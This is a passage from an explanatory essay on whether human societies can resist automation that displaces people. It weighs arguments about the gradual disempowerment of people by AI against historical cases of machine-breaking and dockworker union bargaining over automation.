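# Can human societies resist automated systems that displace people?

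## What does it mean for a society to resist an automated system?

Resistance to automation is action people take to stop, slow, reshape or reverse their replacement by machines. It includes strikes, lawsuits, votes, regulations, sabotage and quiet refusal to use a new system. Displacement, the replacement of people by machines, can happen in paid work, as when a supermarket swaps its cashiers for self-service tills, or in decision-making, as when a bank lets a scoring program decide who gets a mortgage.

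Resistance to automation is an old subject, but artificial intelligence makes it more urgent because it might replace people across most kinds of mental work, whereas earlier machines took over particular tasks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace them in each. The common reply that societies would never let this happen, because people would see it coming and fight back, combines three separate questions: whether people resist, whether they succeed, and whether unrest gives them back any control.

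### Displacement, agency and leverage

An automated system can displace people without eliminating their jobs. If a bank keeps its loan officer but has her read out a program's decisions, she earns the same salary but no longer uses her own judgement. She has lost agency, the ability of people, alone or together, to influence the decisions that shape their lives. The loan applicant has probably lost some too, because he could once have explained a bad year to her and perhaps changed her mind.

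*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risks, argues that people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action or understanding every part of an infrastructure, as passengers do on a train they don't drive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, similarly argues that following advice is harmless in itself, but becomes disempowering when it leaves a person with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements not really their own. So how much control people have lost depends less on how many tasks they have handed to machines than on whether they could still change the arrangement if they wanted to.

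Leverage is the power to harm the other side by withholding something it needs, such as work, taxes, votes or obedience. Train drivers have a lot of leverage because a strike disrupts a city the same morning. Leverage shrinks when the other side has a good outside option, meaning an alternative to reaching an agreement. For example, a manufacturer that can shift production to a non-union plant can wait out a strike. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give employers in general such an option, and unions to lose leverage as a result.

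People can have agency without leverage, or leverage without agency. Conscripts have almost no say over a war, yet they could cripple the war effort by refusing to fight. A parent on a school's advisory committee has some say over the timetable as long as the head teacher is willing to listen, but has little to withhold.

### Coping with a change and stopping it

Writers on AI use "resilience" to mean two different things. In *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025) use it to mean adaptation, the capacity to absorb disruption while preserving human agency and the ability to act effectively. They look for it in individuals who stay focused under stress, in groups whose members help and correct one another, and in organisations that learn from their failures.

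Liu and colleagues collect evidence mostly about coping. One meta-analysis of 37 studies of workplace resilience training found a small average benefit, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which had largely faded by later follow-ups. Another study followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant, and found that they resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. Liu and colleagues are careful to treat this kind of result as evidence about productivity. It doesn't show whether the agents could have kept the assistant out if they had wanted to. The framework does call for people with the authority to override a recommendation or pause a system. That is a real form of agency, but they exercise it inside a workplace that has already adopted the system.

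Fernando Barrio, who teaches business and law at Queen Mary University of London, sets a more demanding standard in Imagining the Digital Future's *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience*, a collection of expert essays. He says resilience requires the ability to step outside a system and refuse its outcomes when they are unjust. He predicts that many people will learn to phrase their appeals and adjust their behaviour to suit an algorithm, which he considers closer to coping than to resilience. He thinks this adaptation turns into dependency when people have no alternative.

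Adaptation can even weaken resistance. A translator who retrains as an editor of machine translations has adapted well, but no longer has a reason to strike. Anyone who cites human resilience in response to worries about disempowerment therefore needs to show that people stop or redirect such changes, not just that they get used to them.

### The resilience argument in five steps

In its strong form, the argument that people will keep control runs as follows:

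1. People notice that they are losing work or influence.
2. Enough of them object.
3. Those who object can act together.
4. They hold something the system needs, or can find a weakness in it.
5. What they win lasts.

Resistance can break down at several points. A city might hand the allocation of public housing to a program over ten budget rounds, so that no single vote seems worth a protest. Or residents might notice and not mind, because the waiting list moves faster. If they do mind, they face a collective action problem. They would all gain if they all acted together, but each does better by letting the neighbours go to the meetings.

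If residents get past that and march on the town hall, the city can carry on because it no longer employs housing officers who could walk out in sympathy. Residents might still exploit the program's brittleness, a tendency to fail badly on unusual or deliberately chosen inputs, until the vendor fixes it. If they do win a moratorium, the old staff may have left, and going back may cost more than the council can afford. This is lock-in, where an earlier choice persists, even if everyone regrets it, because reversing it costs so much.

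The chance that all five steps hold can be modest even when each step has a good chance of holding. If, for illustration, each step has an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

A small group in the right position can sometimes resist a system without mass support. A few dozen harbour pilots, for example, could close a port. People who lose can also try again. If each attempt had a 33 per cent chance of success, three independent attempts would give roughly a 70 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

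Attempts to resist an automated system may not be independent of one another. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines institutions around 2049, after the arrival of AI with general abilities, that come to treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck. As they delegate more to machines, people lose the capacity to decide for themselves, which makes each new challenge harder until nobody can mount one. The paper proposes this mechanism for a hypothetical future, but if it is even partly right, a second attempt at resistance would start from a worse position than the first.

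*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes how much influence people have at a given moment from how likely they are to preserve or restore meaningful agency. A lost strike reduces the strikers' current influence, but it does less damage to their long-run prospects unless it also takes away their means of trying again.

A weaker conclusion is that even if organised resistance fails, large-scale displacement would cause enough unrest to halt the process. Jedlička (2026) can imagine something like this in *Why do we need social singularity?*, with gradual disempowerment continuing for a long time until a sudden revolt interrupts it.

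Rioting is an easier fallback because it needs no shared plan or negotiating position, but it also achieves less. Burning down a data centre puts it out of operation, at least for a while, but does not by itself give the crowd a say in what comes next, and whoever commands the police may decide that instead.

### Gradual disempowerment

The case against the resilience argument owes most to Kulveit and colleagues, who build theirs on six claims:

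1. Large systems such as economies and governments shape the collective future and satisfy human preferences fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them in line: deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' own reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the reliance shrinks, people lose influence of both kinds, and outcomes may drift away from what they want.
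4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a drift in one can worsen the drift in others.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to stay alive.

Much of the argument depends on the reliance on people described in the second claim. In the United States, payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. A firm that needs people as workers and customers has to take some account of what they want, even if nobody campaigns for it. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

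Past regimes did appalling things to people, but they still depended on human cooperation. That dependence gave people some influence and eventually brought down systems that could not meet basic needs. If AI removes the need for that cooperation, the recovery of earlier societies is weaker evidence that later ones will recover.

On this account, disempowerment takes two forms. In the first, relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose influence. They might live comfortably on dividends or a basic income while labour's share of the economy falls towards zero. They might keep voting while their politicians rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain existing law. The cultural comparison is with the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states.

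Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure even basic needs. This might happen, for example, if AI systems outcompeted them for land and energy, or if a state that no longer depended on its citizens came to treat them as a nuisance to manage.

Relative disempowerment is the harder case for the resilience argument. When the economy is growing and public services work, people have little reason to notice that they are losing influence, and those who notice may not care much. Absolute disempowerment would be hard to miss, but by then people might have nothing left that they could withhold in order to resist.

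Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice that they were being displaced and coordinate to stop it. They answer that humans might not, chiefly because pressure in one system spreads to the others. They think the outcome is not inevitable and that intervention is still possible, but they add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

The argument also depends on machines becoming better alternatives to people in almost every role. If some essential work proved hard to automate, the people who did it would keep a good deal of leverage, which they might use on behalf of everyone else or for themselves.

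### The objection that people are missing

Jedlička, a researcher at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, examines Kulveit and colleagues' scenario alongside one by Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He objects that both include only reinforcing feedback, which amplifies a change, and omit the opposite kind, which pushes a system back when it strays, as a thermostat does. In both, he argues, people become "relatively static onlookers" in their own history. He blames technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adjust.

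Jedlička then lists some ways people might push back. They act on what they believe a technology means for them, and the belief can have large effects whether or not it is true. For example, depositors who think a sound bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Shared beliefs can also turn into organised movements, with people who have lost work or autonomy opposing those whose livelihoods depend on AI. People who feel that someone is taking away a freedom often try to get it back, which psychologists call reactance. Institutions also differ from place to place. He thinks the European Union, with its tradition of workers' rights and social security, may absorb the shock better than other places, which makes a uniform worldwide outcome less likely.

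This criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is partly fair. They discuss strikes, boycotts and revolution, consider whether markets, states and culture might keep one another in check, and give reasons for expecting each of these to weaken. But they say much less about what people would do as these weakened, and Jedlička is right that people's responses could change the course of events.

He argues that conflict is likely, but he does not predict that resistance will win. He calls the outcomes "indeterminate". An upheaval might redirect the development of AI, but if the authorities suppress it, the existing order may come out stronger and change may be delayed for decades. He concedes that the direct impact of nineteenth-century machine-breaking was often short-lived. Even his "social singularity", the point at which the expectation of advanced AI provokes a response strong enough to alter AI's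 course, could speed the technology up or hold it back. He also says that he has no complete predictive model and that the conditions under which his mechanisms become decisive still need to be worked out.

Jedlička gives good grounds for expecting people to notice and object, and some grounds for expecting them to organise. He adds little on whether they would have enough leverage or whether their gains would last.

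### Slow adoption

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more relaxed about the pace of change, for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. If so, the reliance on human work that Kulveit and colleagues see as a protection would continue in a different form.

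They base this on how technologies spread, which they divide into three stages. A review on the legal site Jotwell gives an example: building a new language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion. Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change their routines, and sometimes the law has to change too. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will take decades.

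In their later guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect gradual effects even if AI systems keep improving fast. Rapid adoption in work where mistakes have serious consequences would therefore be evidence against their forecast, but an impressive new model would not. They add that the long process of bringing AI from the laboratory into daily use gives people "many points of leverage", meaning occasions to shape the outcome, such as when a hospital decides what a diagnostic program may do unsupervised. Such occasions give people less leverage than having something to withhold would.

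Slow adoption can look like successful resistance. A hospital whose procurement rules delay a system by twelve years has held it back as effectively as a strong union might have, but nobody has won that delay or promised to maintain it. Slow adoption also doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues think could happen through many small shifts without any single dramatic advance. A slower change gives people more time to organise, but if it is spread over thirty years, they may not see an obvious reason to.

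The friction that delays the adoption of automated systems also delays society's response to it. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of an institution that cannot reform itself is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the known drawbacks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they urge governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, chiefly harm from the misuse of AI. They think this needs only ordinary policymaking, done well, but they admit that the United States is not good at that and that its record on resilience so far has been underwhelming.

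## What happened when workers broke machines?

Between 1811 and 1832, English textile workers and farm labourers smashed machines to delay their use. Most of these workers had no vote, and the law banned most union activity until the 1820s, so they had few gentler ways to put pressure on employers. They won higher wages in some places and kept machines out of a few trades for years, but they did not save the hand production of cloth. The government sent troops against them and hanged some of them.

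### The Luddites

The first Luddites were framework knitters in and around Nottingham who made stockings on hand-operated machines called frames. Their trade had used this type of machine for about two centuries. Many knitters rented their frames from hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work and paid for it by the piece.

The trouble began in February 1811, when, according to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, knitters at Arnold, a village outside Nottingham, broke into workshops, removed the jack-wires from the frames and left them in local churches. The hosiers could have the wires back if they paid fair rates, hired only men who had served an apprenticeship, stopped paying in goods instead of cash, and stopped using large frames to make inferior stockings known as "cut-ups".

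The hosiers refused. On 11 March knitters from the surrounding villages gathered in Nottingham market place to complain, and after magistrates dispersed them, some went to Arnold and destroyed about 60 frames. A public meeting two weeks later condemned the attacks but resolved to put piece rates back up. After a few more attacks, this brought quiet until the autumn. Then trade worsened, and hosiers brought in more wide frames, which let them replace men with lower-paid women. On 10 November a group attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. Someone shot one attacker dead, but the others got in and destroyed all the wide frames, leaving the standard ones alone.

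The knitters worked mostly in small bands, often in disguise, and claimed to follow a "General Ludd" who did not exist. Their neighbours protected them. Officials and hosiers offered £2,000 for information, but according to *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952), nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite. The bands had destroyed about 1,000 of 25,000 frames by the time the Midlands attacks died down in February 1812, according to *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005).

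Croppers in Yorkshire were highly skilled men who trimmed the raised surface of woollen cloth with hand shears. The shearing frame did the same job mechanically and could eliminate their trade. Attacks on the frames began near Huddersfield in February 1812 and spread to Leeds. Within a fortnight, most frames outside the largest mills had been smashed by croppers or disabled by frightened owners. The croppers then turned to the large mills. About 300 people wrecked one at Horbury on 9 April, but three days later soldiers drove off an attack on William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, and two Luddites died. Croppers later assassinated another mill owner, William Horsfall, and the campaign shifted from breaking machines to raiding houses for weapons.

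In Lancashire the main target was the power loom. It is harder to tell what each group in the crowds wanted, because food prices had soared and weavers, political radicals and hungry townspeople often marched together. The crowd that rioted over food at Macclesfield on 13 April attacked a steam-powered factory at Edgley the next day. At Middleton, the defenders of Daniel Burton's steam-loom factory killed five people and wounded eighteen before a crowd of colliers returned to continue the attack.

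Textile workers had tried lawful means first. They petitioned against Parliament's 1809 repeal of the ban on hiring unapprenticed workers in the woollen trades, in one case reportedly with more than 130,000 signatures, but without success. Parliament acted much faster against the frame-breakers, raising the maximum penalty from fourteen years' transportation to death in the Frame-Breaking Act of 1812. The government also sent 12,000 troops to the affected districts, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's armies in the Peninsula four years earlier. By Horn's count, the courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813 and sent dozens more to Australia. Smaller waves of frame-breaking continued until early 1817.

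The gains did not last long. Nottingham hosiers raised wages and stopped making cut-ups for a time, and the Yorkshire shearing frames stood idle for part of 1812. In 1814 Parliament repealed the Elizabethan apprenticeship laws and the power of officials to set wages. Lancashire weavers smashed about 1,000 looms in 21 factories in 1826, more destruction than their county had seen in 1812. Power weaving spread anyway, and cropping and handloom weaving eventually died out as mass occupations.

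### The Swing riots

Labourers threshed grain by hand, beating it with a flail to separate it from the husk. Farms had little other work in winter, so threshing could supply up to half of a labourer's income in those months. A horse-driven threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. Most labourers in the south and east of England had no land and were hired by the day or week, so a farmer who bought a machine could leave local labourers without wages until spring.

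The riots broke out in Kent in the summer of 1830, after a failed harvest, and took their name from "Captain Swing", another invented leader. Over the following months labourers burned barns and hayricks, sent threatening letters and demanded higher wages. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, but the authorities executed only nineteen people, nine of them for breaking machines. They also transported more than 200 machine-breakers.

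Historians had long blamed the riots on threshing machines, poverty, poor relief and the enclosure of common land, but could not separate the effects of each. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to separate them by comparing 9,674 parishes, the small districts into which England and Wales were divided. They located threshing machines through regional newspaper advertisements, usually for the sale or lease of a farm, and through official surveys of agriculture. The chance of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with at least one recorded machine and 13.6 per cent in those with none.

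That gap alone doesn't prove that the machines caused the riots. Parishes with machines may have differed in other ways, and farmers may have avoided buying one where they expected trouble, which would make the machines' effect look smaller than it was. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected how many machines a parish had but gave labourers no other reason to riot, and chose soil. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and wheat was harder to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had half as many recorded machines as parishes with none, and roughly half as much rioting.

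This is evidence of causation only if clay parishes were calmer in 1830 solely because they had fewer machines. Caprettini and Voth show that clay parishes resembled others in population density, occupations and spending on the poor, and had been no more peaceful before 1830. These findings support that assumption, though the comparison of earlier unrest rests on only 679 incidents over seventy years. It also can't rule out that wheat districts suffered more from something particular to 1830, such as the bad harvests.

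The soil method implies that each recorded machine led to about 6.5 additional riots, while a simple regression gives fewer than 0.4. The larger number is hard to take literally because many machines were probably never advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had an advertisement mentioning one. If one in nine machines was recorded everywhere, the estimate would fall to about 0.7 riots per actual machine, which is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

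Caprettini and Voth also found that the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town. They suggest that labourers who could find a job elsewhere left instead of rioting. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which families had once kept a cow or a few sheep. They regard both results as suggestive, because the soil method does not work well on smaller samples. If they are right, the people with the worst alternatives fought hardest, and they also had the least bargaining power.

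### How the riots spread

The labourers had no national organisation, but their protest spread across most of England within a few months. *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (Aidt, Leon and Satchell, 2021) examines how it spread, using data on 2,818 riots over forty weeks.

The researchers' main difficulty was that neighbouring parishes tend to be poor in the same way at the same time, so two riots a few miles apart may have a common cause. They dealt with this by comparing each parish with itself from week to week, because a parish's soil, farms and level of poverty hardly changed between June 1830 and April 1831, while the number of riots nearby changed a great deal. They also allowed for anything that affected the whole country in a given week and, in most versions of the analysis, for separate trends in each parish.

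A riot within ten kilometres raised the expected number of riots in a parish the following week by 0.0029, compared with an average of 0.0054 riots per parish per week. A typical parish had 34 neighbours, so one riot led to about 0.1 further riots in the surrounding area a week later. At the height of the unrest, it led to about 1.7. In an earlier version of the study, Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2017) estimated that contagion multiplied the effect of local social and economic conditions by 2.65.

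News seems to have travelled by word of mouth. Riots spread more readily around local fairs, where people met to trade, but parishes near a coach stop or a newspaper were no more susceptible than others. Aidt and colleagues conclude that local activists also helped the riots to spread. Their rough measure of political organisation was the number of petitions each parish had recently sent to Parliament on subjects such as slavery and Catholic rights. Arson and threatening letters, which one or two people could manage, spread about twice as readily as machine-breaking and other actions that needed a crowd.

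Arrests reduced later rioting in the parish where they took place but had no measurable effect on neighbouring parishes. The authorities were slow to act, partly because they relied on local volunteers, many of whom sympathised with the rioters. Aidt and colleagues give three reasons why the unrest ended: each parish had a limited number of targets, spring brought more farm work, and a new government took office in November and arrested about 2,000 people within a month.

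The labourers solved the collective action problem locally, among people who knew one another. One local success led to another until they had something like a national movement, which may also have helped to bring about the Reform Act of 1832. But this kind of coordination works better for spreading a tactic than for maintaining a common position afterwards. Employers conceded higher wages after the riots, but the labourers soon lost them.

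### What the machine-breakers won

The labourers lost their wage rises, but most of the threshing machines did not return. Hobsbawm, who later wrote a history of the riots with George Rudé, thought it a paradox that these "helpless" farm workers had probably been the most effective machine-breakers of all. Horn estimates that the machines' return was delayed by a generation or more across most of southern England. An earlier version of Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* reports that the adoption of new technology and patenting both slowed for decades in the affected areas, but the main text of the published article does not repeat this result.

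Machine-breakers had delayed other technologies too, as the following cases from Griffin and Horn show.

| Place and date of the attacks | Machine | Length of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Somerset, 1776 and 1781 | Spinning jenny | Until the late 1780s |
| Leicester, 1787 | Mechanised spinning | Apparently about a generation |
| Wiltshire, 1799–1802 | Gig mill, for raising the surface of cloth | Until after 1815 in most places |
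| Yorkshire, 1812 | Shearing frame | Brief |
| Southern England, 1830–32 | Threshing machine | At least a generation in most areas |

A delay of ten or twenty years could let an older worker finish his career, but it helped his children less and did not protect the district. The Wiltshire cloth workers had perhaps the clearest success in any manufacturing trade. Their employers could not easily move, but customers could buy elsewhere, and during those same years the region was losing business to Yorkshire and wool as a whole was losing ground to cotton.

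Threshing was different in ways that helped the labourers. A Hampshire farmer who went back to the flail did not lose his land to a rival in Yorkshire. The radical journalist William Cobbett also thought the machines weren't especially profitable. He argued after the riots that farmers might as well pay men to thresh when those men would otherwise be doing useless work while underfed. Many farmers seem to have agreed. In one part of Wiltshire they put their machines out for the crowd to destroy, and magistrates in several places advised farmers to give them up. The Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, reminded the magistrates that the law protected machines like any other property.

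This suggests that the labourers succeeded because their employers only half wanted the machines. The cotton masters of Lancashire wanted power looms much more, or at least feared being the last to buy them.

### France in 1789

French workers broke machines on a large scale during the French Revolution, more than twenty years before the Luddites. On 14 July 1789, the day Parisians stormed the Bastille, several hundred woollen workers pushed past royal troops into the manufacturing district outside Rouen and destroyed spinning machines built on English designs. By the end of autumn, crowds in the area had wrecked more than 700 spinning jennies.

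Horn argues that this had a greater effect on French industry than Luddism had on British industry, because French manufacturers could not count on anyone to protect them. Jacques Sauvade, for example, had spent six years and 5,000 livres on machinery for making forks and other metalware at Saint-Étienne. When a crowd gathered outside his workshop in September 1789, he promised to delay his plans and handed two essential cylinders to the mayor. The cylinders disappeared overnight, and the next day a crowd burned the workshop. Troops arrived too late to stop it, possibly on purpose. Sauvade said the authorities refused to look for the culprits for fear of upsetting a fragile local peace. He eventually received 1,500 livres in compensation and moved his fork-making to Mirecourt, in the Vosges, where metalworkers were willing to accept the machines.

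At Troyes, a crowd murdered the mayor the same month, accusing him of favouring machines and failing to deal with the food shortage. The city's rulers banned mechanised spinning the following day, although they expected the ban to put at least 800 people out of work. Local firms dropped their plans to buy new equipment, and substantial investment in machinery did not resume until Napoleon came to power a decade later.

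France punished rioters, as Britain did. The authorities in Normandy trained cannon on the approaches to Rouen and hanged six people. But British manufacturers could expect their government to keep supporting them. James Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny, lost machines to crowds in Lancashire in the 1760s and set up again in Nottinghamshire, where workers were also known for breaking machines. French manufacturers and officials had watched crowds overthrow the people in charge, and many decided that introducing machines was not worth the risk.

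Historians disagree about how much this slowed French industry. Charles Ballot concluded that workers' hostility was not a serious obstacle to mechanisation, and Frank Manuel agreed. Horn disagrees, citing Troyes, where manufacturers told the National Assembly that they had stopped investing because rioters attacked machinery so often. But they said this in a petition for public money, so they had a reason to stress difficulties that were not their fault. Horn also accepts that war, smuggling and shortages of raw materials held French manufacturers back once they did try to mechanise. Fear of rioters probably explains much of the delay in the 1790s and rather less of it afterwards.

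### Bargaining by riot

Hobsbawm called most machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", a way to put pressure on an employer over wages or hiring when unions were weak or illegal. He thought historians had misread it as a doomed revolt against progress. Workers often attacked machines just because they were the most expensive things within reach. Northumberland miners who burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s did not object to the machinery itself, and they won a sizeable pay rise.

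He quotes an 1814 letter in which the town clerk of Nottingham explains how this worked. Knitters had gone on strike against one firm, which was vulnerable because most of its men owned their frames and could simply stop work. Most other firms rented frames to their workers, which gave the firms control over them and left the workers without the leverage to strike. The clerk thought breaking the frames was probably the most effective method against those firms. It also solved a problem of solidarity, because strikebreakers couldn't work on broken frames.

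In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey emphasises the role of the state more. He argues that industrialisation went ahead in Britain once the government sided with the owners of machines against the workers who wanted to stop their use.

The two readings agree more than they seem to. Hobsbawm himself asks how innovating manufacturers prevailed when most of the public was against them, and answers "By means of the state." Between the 1720s and 1812, the government's response changed much more than the workers' methods did. When West Country weavers rioted in 1726 and 1727, the government told both sides to settle, and Parliament approved an agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted. In 1812, Parliament passed the Frame-Breaking Act against their successors.

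Frey's explanation fits the textile trades well, and the contrasting French case also supports it. It fits the Swing riots poorly, because the government supported machine owners as firmly as it ever had and farmers still did not bring the machines back in large numbers. State support made machines safe to own, but their return also depended on whether farmers wanted them.

Hobsbawm's account works best for disputes about pay, where the employer could give way and stay in business. It offers less reason for hope about machines that replace people. He points out that employers usually introduced these in good years, when work was plentiful and opposition hard to rouse. By the time hardship returned, new workers were running the machines. The old hand workers could still smash a competitor's equipment, but they could no longer stop production by refusing to work. The croppers resisted for longer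 because they were skilled and well organised, and still controlled much of the hiring in their trade.

Machine-breaking in England is a mixed precedent for the argument that societies will resist displacement. Workers noticed the threat, objected to it and acted together, which are the steps in the argument that people tend to doubt. They often did so at great risk and with the support of most of their neighbours. But they mostly lacked a way to make their gains last against a hostile government or a competitor in the next county.

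### Gaps in the evidence

Nobody can calculate a success rate from this history because, as Griffin points out, newspapers and officials reported attacks on machines far more often than threats. In 1791 a farmer in Wimbledon installed a threshing machine and offered to thresh his neighbours' grain as well. Labourers muttered about burning it, and local people expected them to. Nobody knows whether they did, and we have a record of the threat only because an agricultural writer happened to mention it.

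Both successful and failed resistance can be missing from the historical record. A manufacturer who decided against a machine because he feared his workers left no wreckage and no court case. Hobsbawm says only that fear of the weavers is supposed to have kept machines out of Norwich. Historians also tend to study machines that were eventually adopted, like the power loom, because those mattered later. If workers ever stopped an invention completely, it may not appear in the history of technology at all. Failed resistance is also hard to count. Threshing machines ran for decades in many places without any recorded protest, and we can't know how many labourers there grumbled, gave up and found other work.

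It is hard to tell how much workers contributed even to the successes. Southern farmers might have been slow to buy threshing machines after 1830 even without the riots, since labour was cheap and the machines were not especially good value. Hobsbawm says he cannot determine how much of the delay was due to the workers and how much to employers' own lack of enthusiasm for the machines.

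## When have unions, professions or governments held a technology back?

The machine-breakers mostly acted outside the law. Twentieth-century dockworkers and printers had legal unions that could bargain over a machine before an employer installed it, and voters could press governments to ban a technology. Some of these groups held a technology back for decades. Others accepted money to stop resisting, or lost when an employer found a way to operate without them.

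### The West Coast docks

In 1960, American dockworkers still moved much cargo by hand. On the West Coast, union rules and local custom limited how much a sling could carry, set the number of men in a gang and made workers handle some cargo more than once. These practices gave employers little reason to buy machinery, since they might have to pay the same number of men anyway.

In October 1960 the longshoremen's union, the ILWU, gave up most of these rules. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change their methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring men they did not need. An employer who introduced a new method had to discuss crew size with the union, but if they disagreed he could set the number himself until an arbitrator ruled. The union kept a minimum gang for general cargo, including four men in the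 ship's hold, and a ban on "speed-up", or overloading individual workers.

In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, making $29 million in all. Part of the money guaranteed longshoremen a certain number of hours' pay each week if the new methods reduced their work, but not if a decline in trade did. The rest paid for other benefits, including early pensions. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could cut their contributions by up to $13,650 a day.

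The guarantee covered only men who were fully registered at the time, so casual workers and later recruits had no claim on the fund. The agreement protected those men but not the number of jobs on the docks. The fund was due to run until July 1966, while the employers' freedom to mechanise lasted much longer. By 1971 the union was demanding more of the container work and a full week's guaranteed pay, and it went on strike that summer.

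Employers have cited the 1960 agreement ever since. In a later bargaining round, they asked the union to return to the agreement's "original intent", according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In a letter about a Los Angeles terminal, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) presented the agreement as part of a long tradition of welcoming new technology. The only fully autonomous cranes in American ports are on the West Coast, according to *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, a 2025 article in Labor Notes, a magazine for union activists.

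West Coast dockworkers gave up protection against mechanization in 1960 in exchange for money, and they now look to legislators to restore some of that protection. In March 2026 the governor of Washington State signed a law that permanently bars ports from spending public money on automated cargo-handling equipment, including equipment that a person can monitor and take control of. Longshore unions backed the law, Chirls reports in *This U.S. state just banned public funding for port automation*. The law covers Seattle and Tacoma but does not restrict private funding.

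### The East Coast docks

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, won a levy on containerised cargo, the container royalty, to compensate its members for work lost when containers arrived. Employers have paid the royalty since 1960, and the current contract still sets each of the first three royalties at a dollar a ton. The royalty gives ILA members a continuing share of the trade that containers made possible, unlike the ILWU's fund, which was a temporary payment for giving up its rules.

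The ILA has also kept full automation out of its ports. Its previous contract prohibited fully automated terminals, according to S&P Global (2023), and Fortune (2024) quotes a clause that blocked semi-automated equipment until both sides had agreed on staffing and job protection. When that contract expired, the union struck for three days in October 2024 and shut down container shipping on the East and Gulf Coasts. Fortune (2025) put the number of strikers at 45,000, and Labor Notes put it at 20,000. They returned to work with a promise that top hourly pay would rise from $39 to $63 over six years, but without an agreement on automation.

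Talks on automation collapsed in November. The ILA told members that both full and partial automation destroyed jobs and that it would accept new technology only with "a human being" in control. The two sides settled in January 2025, a week before the union's deadline for another strike.

The resulting contract, published by the employers' alliance USMX, runs until 2030. It bars fully automated terminals, defined as "devoid of human interaction", and remote-controlled cranes for loading and unloading ships. It also bans employers from using automation, artificial intelligence or quantum computing for clerical work.

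Employers may introduce other new technology, but they must first negotiate staffing and job protection with the union. Local talks can last 120 days. A joint committee then has 30 days to settle what remains, and the dispute goes to binding arbitration within another 30. The union can therefore delay a machine for about six months and bargain over its crew, but it cannot block the machine indefinitely. An employer that breaks the technology rules has to pay $10,000 a day, and if the employer refuses to admit the violation, the union may withhold labour.

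Employers and the union have disputed the meaning of "fully automated" for years. JOC (2017), a shipping trade journal, reported that employers wanted the term to apply only where driverless vehicles carried containers between the ship's crane and the storage yard. The union's president objected that this would let terminals automate much more work and still call themselves semi-automated. The current contract allows remotely operated yard cranes but requires at least one operator per machine while a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. This rule limits one of the main savings, because one worker watching video screens could otherwise run several cranes.

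Dockworkers had unusually good leverage because ships have to unload somewhere and the contract covers every port on two coasts. A shipping line could not escape the union by moving from Savannah to Charleston. The contract also covers new terminals. If technology lets employers move work off the terminal, such as to a remote control room, they must keep it in the port area and give it to ILA members.

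Politics also helped the union. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 a president can intervene in a port dispute, and presidents of both parties had done so. Joe Biden refused, despite pressure from business groups. Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly supported the union's position on automation before the final talks, and the union's leader gave him "full credit" for the agreement. That praise is weak evidence of how much Trump's statement mattered, because the union's leader had an obvious reason to flatter the incoming president.

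It is still unclear how well the union can enforce the contract. In August 2025 the union sued the Virginia Port Authority, saying the port's operating company had installed automated yard cranes at Norfolk without consulting the union. The authority replied that the operating company was the employer and that the authority itself had no obligation to recognise the contract. A federal judge dismissed the suit in early 2026, but the union can file it again (Chirls, *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*). Labor Notes reported that Virginia planned to add 36 semi-autonomous cranes to the 116 it already had.

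### Fleet Street

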